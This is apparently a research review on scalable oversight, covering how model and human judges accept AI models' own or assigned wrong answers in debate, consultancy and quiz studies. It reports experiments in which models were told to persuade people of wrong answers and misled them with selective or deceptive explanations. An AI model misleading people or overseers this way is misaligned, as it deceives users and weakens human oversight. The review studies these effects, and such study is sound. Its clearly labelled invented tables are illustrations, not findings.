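Their measure takes how often two models agree and corrects it for how often they would agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so plain agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The measure is

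(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure is zero if two models agree only as often as expected from their accuracy. Unlike some earlier measures, it does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in free text, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after they controlled for the answering model's accuracy.

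All the wrong answers in this experiment were the models' own mistakes, because no answers were assigned. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. Qwen2.5-7B had chosen the right option on only 41% of the same questions in multiple-choice form. If it did no better without options, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, or about half. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, a more accurate model from another developer, gives at least 16 of every 49, or about a third.

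Models often choose the same wrong answer. On four-option questions, two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models that were both wrong, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Adding more model judges therefore does little to prevent a mistake that most of them would make.

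Hard questions only partly explain why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, but only slightly more alike on harder questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates question difficulty from similarity between models, using five answers from each model to every question in a graduate-level science test. It pairs answers from two models and, among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, counts how many contain the same wrong answer twice. It then compares this count with an expected figure based on how often both models would be wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. If two models exceed that figure, they share something beyond hard questions and popular wrong options. The same calculation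 for a consultant and its judge would show whether the judge accepts a mistake because most models tend to make it or because these two models are alike.

A judge that resembles the consultant does not always accept more mistakes, however. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model write programs for competition problems and defend them before a smaller model from the same family. When they replaced the judge with the consultant's own model, the judge's score, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong programs, rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Models in these experiments were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right about 76% to 91% of proposed solutions. A judge can trace a program on an example and see it fail, even if it might have written the same bug. Shared mistakes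 are probably more dangerous where checking an answer means recalling the same fact or accepting the same assumption.

People's mistakes also overlap somewhat with models' mistakes. Goel and colleagues cite image-recognition research in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. That research is only loosely relevant to judging arguments, and people may react to arguments differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. Model judges also varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. With human judges, the gap in Kenton and colleagues' results could differ in size and perhaps in direction.

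### Own mistakes in newer models

Elasky and colleagues measured how often newer judges accept a model's own mistakes, and how much a defence adds to that rate. They did not assign wrong answers, so their results can't show whether assigned wrong answers are more convincing than a model's own mistakes. Besides the programming problems, they used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and produces a new grid. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer followed by the consultant's defence of it.

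The rates below come from dividing the judges' errors by the number of wrong or right answers in each experiment.

| Consultant and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with defence | Right answers accepted, answer alone | Right answers accepted, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 36% | 49% | 83% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 40% | 70% | 65% | 96% |
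| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 40% | 42% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 64% | 61% | 94% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 32% | 38% | 79% | 84% |

These judges accepted far more right answers than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart better than "equally convinced" suggests. On the puzzles, the defence made judges more likely to accept both wrong and right answers, and the difference between the two acceptance rates changed by at most about five points in any pairing. The defence seems to have made judges more agreeable without making them better or worse at spotting mistakes. On the programs, it had little effect on either rate, so most of what convinced the judge was already in the answer.

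The puzzle results are based on fewer than 50 wrong answers for each pairing. They also depend on the set-up. In the team's earlier experiments, the same two Opus models had a false acceptance rate of 100%.

### Where the wrong option comes from

An assigned wrong answer can be a poor match for the mistake a model would make on the same question. For most multiple-choice sets, Kenton and colleagues paired the right answer with a wrong option chosen at random. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong, each time because it favors one particular wrong option. The random choice includes that option only a third of the time. On the other two thirds of these questions, the model will probably choose the right answer, so its overall error rate falls to about 10%, and the consultant has to defend a wrong option that the model never favored.

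Assigning wrong answers at random therefore tends to make them easier to reject, and it leaves many of the model's own mistakes out of the experiment. The Colombian law results suggest that this matters in practice, since the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

The other sets in Kenton and colleagues' experiments got their wrong options in different ways:

- For the science-fiction stories, they used Khan and colleagues' questions, with the best distractor as the wrong option.
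- For school mathematics, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs for each problem and used one that gave the wrong result. Gemini 1.5 Pro was defending a real mistake, but one that a weaker model had made.
- For formal logic, they took a correct chain of reasoning and reversed its statements, for example by changing "is" to "is not". A model that reasoned badly would be unlikely to produce a text like that.

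Averages over assigned wrong answers mix answers a model might well give with others it almost certainly wouldn't. Experiments on models' own mistakes have a milder version of this problem. Recchia and colleagues reduced their law and surgery questions to one right and one wrong option, and experts checked that a clear right answer remained. The model could therefore make only the mistake the researchers had left available.

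A researcher assigning wrong answers could make them more realistic by asking several models each question and using their most common wrong answer. This is inexpensive and works for questions that aren't multiple choice, but the consultant would still be defending an answer it may not hold.

### Separating difficulty from belief

To find out why judges accept more of a model's own mistakes, researchers need two models to defend the same wrong answer to the same question, one that would give that answer itself and one that wouldn't. Any difference in how often judges accept the answer then can't come from the question or the answer.

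In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested half of this comparison, the mistakes that models really make. They asked pairs of models difficult questions and kept the 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. Each model then defended its own answer in a debate, with a weaker model as judge. The judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as chance. Always siding with the generally better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. Hearing an opponent defend the right answer gave these weak judges little protection against the mistakes.

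Jiang and colleagues left assigned positions to future work. To complete the design, each model would also defend the answer the other gave. Other questions, which both models answered correctly, would supply ordinary assigned wrong answers. The acceptance rates below are invented to show how the comparison would work.

| Questions | Who defends the wrong answer | False acceptance rate (invented) |
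|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | The model that gave the wrong answer | 70% |
| One model is wrong | The model that gave the right answer | 60% |
| Both models are right | Either model | 40% |

With these numbers, 10 of the 30 points between own mistakes and ordinary assigned wrong answers would come from the model holding the answer, and the other 20 from the questions and the wrong options. If the first two rates were equal, Kenton and colleagues' explanation would be nearly sufficient, though it would have to include tempting options as well as difficult questions. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, which is a reason to expect at least some difference.

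The two models may also differ in how persuasive they are. In Jiang and colleagues' first pairing, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on about 64% of the disagreements and GPT-4o on about 36%, so GPT-4o held most of the wrong answers. Pooling all the questions would therefore mix the effect of holding an answer with the effect of being GPT-4o. Researchers could calculate the difference separately for the questions GPT-4o got wrong and those Claude got wrong, then average the two figures with equal weight. If one model is generally more persuasive, its advantage raises one figure and lowers the other, so it cancels out in the average.

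The experiment would be manageable, since detecting a difference between 50% and 40% takes about 385 wrong answers in each group, and fewer if the analysis compares the two rationales question by question. But using only questions on which two models disagree excludes every case where both give the same wrong answer. If mistakes are as widely shared as the studies above suggest, judges could find these wrong answers the most convincing.

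A version with a single model would keep those cases. The model would defend its own mistake, then researchers would tell it the right answer and ask it to defend the same mistake again. They would have to check that it had really changed its mind, for instance by asking the question again in different words. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose to argue for the right answer to school mathematics problems once they told it the answer. It might be harder to persuade a model that its answer to a disputed legal question was wrong, and a model that did accept the correction might concede to the judge instead of defending the mistake.

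## Does a model argue less well for an answer it does not hold?

A model probably does argue less well for an answer it does not hold, but the most direct evidence comes from moral questions that have no correct answer. In experiments on those questions, models won more often when they defended a position they already held, which suggests that assigned wrong answers are less convincing than a model's own mistakes. However, researchers who assign an answer usually also tell the model to persuade the judge, which may make a wrong answer more convincing than an ordinary explanation would.

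### Reluctance and persuasion

A model trained to be honest may argue badly for an answer it rejects, as the concessions in Khan and colleagues' debates suggest. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers would understate how often judges believe a model's own mistakes.

An instruction to persuade may instead make a model argue better for a wrong answer, because it gives the model a reason to hide weak points. When judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies asked about contrary evidence and got none, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none. A consultant that had misread the story would have no reason to hide evidence, and might quote the passage that contradicts its answer when asked.

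Khan and colleagues also varied whether the experts could show a model judge only verified quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, which the researchers attributed to how much easier it is to lie without quoting. Most everyday model answers also lack checked quotations, so a model has the same opportunity to mislead in them.

Arguing for an assigned answer may be more like honestly explaining one's own answer than it seems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model explaining its own answer has no access to the process that produced it, so the explanation can be coherent but have little to do with the real cause. If this is right, a model that has made a mistake may also pick out the facts that suit its answer, without being told to.

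The direction of the bias depends on which effect is larger. Suppose judges would accept 45% of a model's own mistakes when the model explains them in the ordinary way. If an instruction to persuade adds 10 points and not holding the answer takes away 15, judges will accept 40% of assigned wrong answers to the same questions. If the instruction adds 15 points and not holding the answer takes away 10, they will accept 50%. These invented numbers assume that the effects add up, which may be wrong. The instruction could have a larger effect when the model does not hold the answer.

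### Debates about moral dilemmas

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* studied belief separately from truth by using questions with no correct answer. One scenario asks a scientist whether to keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another in every pairing, on 145 scenarios where all four had stable views. Each model argued both sides, in three turns of about 200 words, and the prompt forbade it to concede. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, was the only judge.

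o3 was the most persuasive debater. When both sides wrote at the same time, it won 80% of its debates against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Claude won 63% against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini.

These win rates compare models with one another. To measure the effect of belief, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two players, one defending the model's own position and one opposing it, and gave each player an Elo rating, the scale used in chess. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's should win with probability

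1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own positions. The size of the difference is uncertain, though. Gemini's rating fell sharply for positions it did not hold in simultaneous debates, but only a little when the debaters spoke in turn. In consultancy, too, models won more often with positions they held, whether they had chosen the position or not.

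The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-5-chat, to compare single arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat more often rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, who find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but doubt how far this applies to language models.

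A simpler explanation for both results is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to pick the same position each time a scenario came up, whoever was arguing, with average agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the format. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs substantially influenced its choices.

Many of the scenarios are also lopsided, such as the one that asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. The debaters seem to have had similar priorities, since they put the law first whenever it conflicted with a promise. If the judge shared those priorities, a debater defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too, and could win with the worse argument. Agreement with the judge would not explain why some models lost more than others when they changed sides, but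 those differences may be noise.

Another difficulty is that the prompts described a judge whose character was meant to clash with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person inclined to take the law into their own hands, although the actual judge was neutral. Models were therefore often defending their own view to an imagined opponent and the opposite view to an imagined ally. Arguments written for an ally may work less well on a neutral reader.

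When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side, the models often switched to the one the imagined judge would like, but rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. The side a model chooses is therefore not always the one it holds. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in open consultancy by using the answer the model gave to a plain question.

Even without these difficulties, the experiment would measure the effect of belief, not of error. A model that is wrong about a fact has to defend its answer against evidence, such as the sentence about the two ducts in the cystic duct example, but no sentence can refute a moral position in the same way. Carro and colleagues also kept only scenarios on which the models' views were stable, while some of a model's own mistakes disappear when someone asks the question again.

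### Arguments written to order

Several experiments show that models can argue convincingly for answers someone else has picked, but none compares these arguments with the ones models make for their own wrong answers.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who tried to steer them to an assigned answer. That answer was wrong about half the time, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

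People accepted 46% of the wrong answers that Claude defended and 35% of those that the paid persuaders defended. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. So Claude's advantage over the paid persuaders was larger when it had to argue for a wrong answer.

The quiz takers who worked alone provide a baseline for the 46%. They were wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 45% for people Claude was trying to mislead, so Claude's arguments added about 15 points. People would probably have made the remaining errors anyway. False acceptance rates from other experiments also include such errors, so they are hard to compare when the questions differ in difficulty.

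Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", which were associated with higher acceptance. Cautious words like "maybe" made no detectable difference. This analysis was exploratory and only counted words, but it gives some reason to doubt that a little hedging makes an assigned wrong answer much less convincing.

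Quiz takers' acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the last, while their acceptance of its right answers hardly changed. They also became more sceptical after a question on which Claude argued for the wrong answer and they stayed confident of the right one. Users of a model that is usually right would have fewer such experiences, so this experiment may understate how readily they would accept an occasional mistake.

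In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude and replaced some of the questions with ones on finance and conspiracy theories. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 17.5 points lower than that of people working alone. The researchers concluded that the safeguards built into the two models had not stopped them from misleading people.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because..." for a set of news headlines, without asking it to persuade anyone. When the label was wrong, they called the explanation deceptive. They ranked several versions of each explanation and picked from the top, because they wanted to see the effect of the best deceptive explanations.

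The 589 participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only labels, and others saw labels with explanations. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

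Danry and colleagues also compared deceptive explanations with honest ones, though they had not planned to do so in advance. The deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, so an honest explanation could change their ratings only a little, while a deceptive one could change them a lot. The difference would then depend more on people's initial ratings than on which explanations were better.

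Explanations that did not logically support their conclusions were also less effective at making people believe false headlines, by about 0.35 points. To apply this result to a model's own mistakes, researchers would need to know how often the model's explanations of those mistakes logically support their conclusions.

A year earlier, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had described a larger version of the experiment that included trivia. One of their examples treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classifies as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. A mistake like this in the answer key makes people look more gullible than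 they are, even when the researchers assign every wrong answer themselves.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, the wrong answers were close to being right. For each of 500 commonsense questions, the researchers chose a "second-best" option that they considered only slightly worse than the official answer. For example, one question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 had to argue for "trouble", which would not badly mislead someone who accepted it. The prompt told the model to convince its audience and not to acknowledge that any other option was possible.

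The experiment compared how convincing people found the same wrong option before and after they read the explanation. They rated it 1, 3 or 5.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Rating before reading | Rating after reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but two of them are tiny. The ratings before reading should not depend on which model wrote the explanation, yet they differ by up to 0.78 points, more than any model's explanations raised them. GPT-4's explanations may have been much better than the others, or its raters may just have started from a lower score.

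Raters gave GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. This fits the researchers' view that such explanations mislead mostly by presenting true things selectively. They expected models to use the same tactics when explaining right answers but did not collect those explanations to check.

### What honesty training may hold back

Most of the models in these experiments had gone through training that rewards honesty. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation because such training may make it harder for a consultant or debater to defend a wrong answer. They cite a similar discussion by Khan and colleagues, and suggest repeating their experiments with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but don't train to be honest or harmless.

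A comparison with helpful-only models would show whether the weakness comes from unwillingness. If a helpful-only model defended wrong answers better than the standard version, and right answers about equally well, honesty training would be the likely cause. Even then, an assigned wrong answer would not be equivalent to a mistake, because a helpful-only model that knows the right answer may still struggle to argue well for the wrong one without a line of reasoning that led it there.

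Some evidence suggests that models can defend wrong answers well but do so inconsistently. Khan and colleagues used ratings to pick the most persuasive of 16 arguments, and these ratings varied more for the wrong side than for the right side. The researchers inferred that a model on the wrong side has many poor arguments available, and that the selection removes them.

In their debates, Kenton and colleagues found no substantial difference between using the best of four versions and using only one. Their selection was milder than that of Khan and colleagues, and they chose the best version with the debater's own model, while Khan and colleagues used the judge's model. In a debate, the opponent can also answer a better argument for the wrong side.

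Comparisons with people give mixed results. Claude misled more quiz takers than Liu and colleagues' paid persuaders did, but GPT-4 was much worse than human experts at misleading Michael and colleagues' judges. The experts could search a long story for quotations, while the paid persuaders wrote a few words per question. How good a model seems at misleading people therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

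The usual advantage of arguing for the correct answer also doesn't show how much honesty training matters. Kenton and colleagues compared five debater set-ups, and all were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. This could be because the truth is easier to defend, because models argue better for answers they hold, or because they are reluctant to mislead. On most of these questions, the strongest debater held the correct answer, so all three explanations predict the same result.

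### Which effect is larger?

The experiments differ in whether the prompt asked the model to persuade and whether the researchers checked what it held.

| Study | Did the prompt ask for persuasion? | Did the researchers check what the model held? | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Yes, before the debates | Positions the model held and positions it did not |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with a direct question | The model's own mistakes and all assigned wrong answers |
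| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Claude, paid people and no help |
| Danry and colleagues | No | No | Deceptive explanations, honest explanations and bare labels |
| *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* | Yes | No | Ratings before and after an explanation |

None of these studies pairs a model's own mistake with the explanation the model would ordinarily give for it. Kenton and colleagues come closest, but their consultant was still trying to persuade.

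Still, the quiz gives a rough upper limit on how much an instruction to persuade can add. Claude's arguments for wrong answers raised people's error rate by about 15 points compared with no argument. Ordinary explanations of the same answers would probably have misled some people too, so the instruction itself probably added less than that. Danry and colleagues' results support this, because GPT-3's explanations changed people's beliefs even though nobody had told it to persuade.

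It is harder to estimate how much worse a model argues for an answer it does not hold. Carro and colleagues' ratings suggest that it does argue worse, but the judge's own opinions may account for much of the difference. The concessions in Khan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because a consultant that admits its answer is wrong has clearly argued worse than one that believed its answer. But they cannot show how common weaker forms of the problem are, such as a half-hearted argument that never concedes.

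When the question and the wrong answer are the same, experiments that assign the answer probably understate how convincing a model's own mistakes are, though the evidence is weak. The main exception is an experiment that generates many arguments and keeps the most persuasive one. Someone who asks a model an ordinary question usually sees the first explanation it writes, so a persuasion rate based on the best of 16 arguments could easily be too high.

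## How often do people accept a model's own mistakes?

In three studies where the rate can be calculated, people accepted between 63% and 69% of the wrong answers that OpenAI's models gave without being told to mislead. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and two of the studies used questions chosen to be hard, so the figures may not hold for newer models or easier questions. It is also unclear whether people would have accepted assigned wrong answers more or less often, because no study has tested both kinds on the same people and questions.

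### People who consulted an unreliable assistant

The first oversight study built on a model's own mistakes came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model then check the results. The study used a simplified version, with an answer key instead of experts.

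The assistant was a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, and nobody told it which answer to support. Participants could ask it anything while they worked through 100 four-option questions. One group answered exam questions from many subjects, and the other answered QuALITY questions with five minutes per story.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
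| The model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| The model, using the best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |

Bowman and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted the model's mistakes, but the error rates give a rough upper limit. On the exam questions, people using the model were wrong about 25% of the time, while the model alone was wrong about 43% of the time. Even if every human error came from accepting one of the model's mistakes, people accepted no more than 57% of those mistakes. The limit is the same for the story questions. Both limits assume that the model did as well on the participants' 100 questions as on the full set, and that it gave the same answers in conversation.

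The result may be too favorable. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also dropped one of the five people in each group because that person did far better than the others without help.

Participants thought their questioning had helped. Some asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the problem, and some put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

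Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on the story questions. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking to the model did harm, but it does make it less likely that clever questioning explains the gain.

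Recchia and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who scores 57% alone on four-option questions, guessing at random when they don't know, knows the answer to about 43% of them. If the model is right on 57% of the rest and they defer to it, they will score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues found. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, five points below the actual score, so something else must have helped there. Some participants searched the story for passages that the model mentioned, which is a likely reason.

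A person who follows this strategy rejects a mistake only if they already know the answer. The strategy would stop working once the model could correctly answer every question its users can.

### A model that is right three times out of four

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose two-option questions that participants could hardly answer alone. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got one question on each subject and first gave their own answer as a probability. These first answers were right 55% of the time. Half the participants then read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. Everyone then talked to the model and gave a final probability, spending about seven minutes on each question.

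The researchers measured changes of mind in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. On average, participants moved towards the model's guess by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who starts undecided would end up 82% confident in the guess after the first shift and 69% confident after the second. People could therefore tell the model's mistakes from its correct answers to some extent, but the mistakes still changed their confidence considerably.

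Each of the 192 participants saw one wrong guess. In 72 of these cases the participant ended up right, so participants accepted the mistake in the other 120, or 63%, though a few of the 120 may have ended at exactly 50%, which the researchers didn't count as right. Participants' overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the right guesses.

Participants' final answers were right on 71% of the questions, compared with 75% if they had always agreed with the model. They corrected 72 of its mistakes but rejected about 103 of its correct answers.

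Participants who had read arguments for both answers moved less towards the guess (1.07, against 1.60 for the others) and were more accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that model judges rejected more of a model's own mistakes when an opponent argued against them. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of accuracy on wrong guesses. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and a planned test showed no reliable benefit.

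Recchia and colleagues used the model's own answers instead of assigning it wrong ones. They wanted to study a situation in which deferring to the model is usually the right choice and just knowing its real answer may bias the judge. They also noted that a model's true response differs from what it does when asked to argue for a wrong answer, which it may or may not do well.

### Mistakes that disappear under questioning

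Recchia and colleagues read and sorted all 72 conversations that ended well. The conversations show how people avoid accepting a model's own mistakes, sometimes by luck.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time and did not overtly contradict itself later | 20 |
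| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and asked someone else | 1 |

If we leave out the 20 cases in which the mistake disappeared, participants accepted 120 of 172 mistakes, or 70%. This rate is probably slightly too high, because the 120 may include conversations in which the model also switched to the right answer.

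The way the researchers collected the mistakes may explain part of the instability. They recorded the model's guess by asking for a single letter, without letting it write out its reasoning first. In conversation, participants asked for details or step-by-step explanations, and a model can reach a different answer when it writes out its reasoning.

One participant's conversations support this explanation. Recchia and colleagues offered a bonus to anyone whose way of questioning improved GPT-3.5's accuracy when the model imitated it. They showed the model a participant's conversation, told it to continue in the same manner, and tested it on 72 other questions. The model normally got 75% of these right, but it got 84.9% right with the conversations of one long-winded participant. The researchers thought the long exchanges had mainly made the model reconsider its first answer.

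The same thing happened with a newer model, GPT-4o, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the first study, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts. Only three wrong answers became right on the second attempt, and in two of those cases ChatGPT's own answer had changed from wrong to right.

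An assigned advocate, by contrast, is instructed to keep defending its answer. A judge who resets the conversation and asks again will get another argument for the same answer, so checking for consistency is much less useful. In experiments where judges can ask questions, assigned wrong answers may therefore seem harder to detect than real mistakes. This doesn't apply when the advocate concedes, as Khan and colleagues' models sometimes did.

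Asking again has limits even with a model's own mistakes. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study noticed that the assistant also changed its answer when the misunderstanding was theirs, so a changed answer doesn't prove the first one was wrong. Recchia and colleagues warned that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose wrong beliefs were consistent with one another. Newer models may be closer to having such consistent beliefs, at least on questions where they give the same wrong answer every time.

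### Checking the answer online

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and let them search the web. The 106 participants were freelancers in Britain who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave a first opinion, read an answer that GPT-4 had chosen and explained, and gave their opinion again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

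Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These didn't help, as participants were right on 73% of the problems with them and 74% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Experts in law, surgery and Lojban later reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of these research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

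More worryingly, after 20 minutes of searching the web for evidence, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when that answer was wrong. This was also true of the second group of recruits, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Several looked for information that contradicted the AI, didn't find any, and took this as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". If a model's answer is wrong because of a detail that laypeople wouldn't think to look up, most of what they find will agree with it. Recchia and colleagues called the participants' behaviour confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of it was reasonable, though, because an answer from a usually reliable source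 deserves some trust when research turns up nothing against it.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's accuracy, but their results show that the right answers could be found online.

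An overall accuracy of 74% is compatible with quite different false acceptance rates. If participants accepted 85% of GPT-4's right answers, they must have accepted about 59% of its mistakes. If they accepted 90% of its right answers, they must have accepted 74% of its mistakes. The first experiment's rate of 63% falls within this range, so 20 minutes of research may not have made much difference.

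### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Participants in Kim and colleagues' first study accepted nine of the 13 wrong answers that ChatGPT gave in its first reply, or 69%. They accepted 33 of its 34 right answers. They also felt slightly more confident when they accepted a mistake (6.15 on a seven-point scale) than when they accepted a right answer (5.97). With so few mistakes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

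Kim and colleagues' second study was much larger, but the researchers assigned the wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often people accept ChatGPT's own mistakes. They asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct and kept the explanation it wrote. The prompt did not ask ChatGPT to persuade anybody, and the researchers said that the replies resembled what it wrote when simply asked the question.

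The 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
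|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Participants agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with unexplained right ones because, on the questions chosen, the wrong answer already looked more plausible to most people. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers only from 78% to 83%. The 83% therefore mostly reflects the choice of questions rather than how well ChatGPT argued.

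Links to sources made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The links were real, and the pages behind them were mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find the right answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this gap may exist because careful people open more links. Sources might help less with a model's own mistakes, because a misleading or misread page can cause those mistakes.

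Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. In one, the answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

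Assigned wrong answers may be especially likely to produce contradictions like this, because a model can repeat the correct figures while defending a conclusion they don't support. But models also contradict themselves without being assigned an answer. In the first study, ChatGPT told a participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, while saying that each city had hosted them twice.

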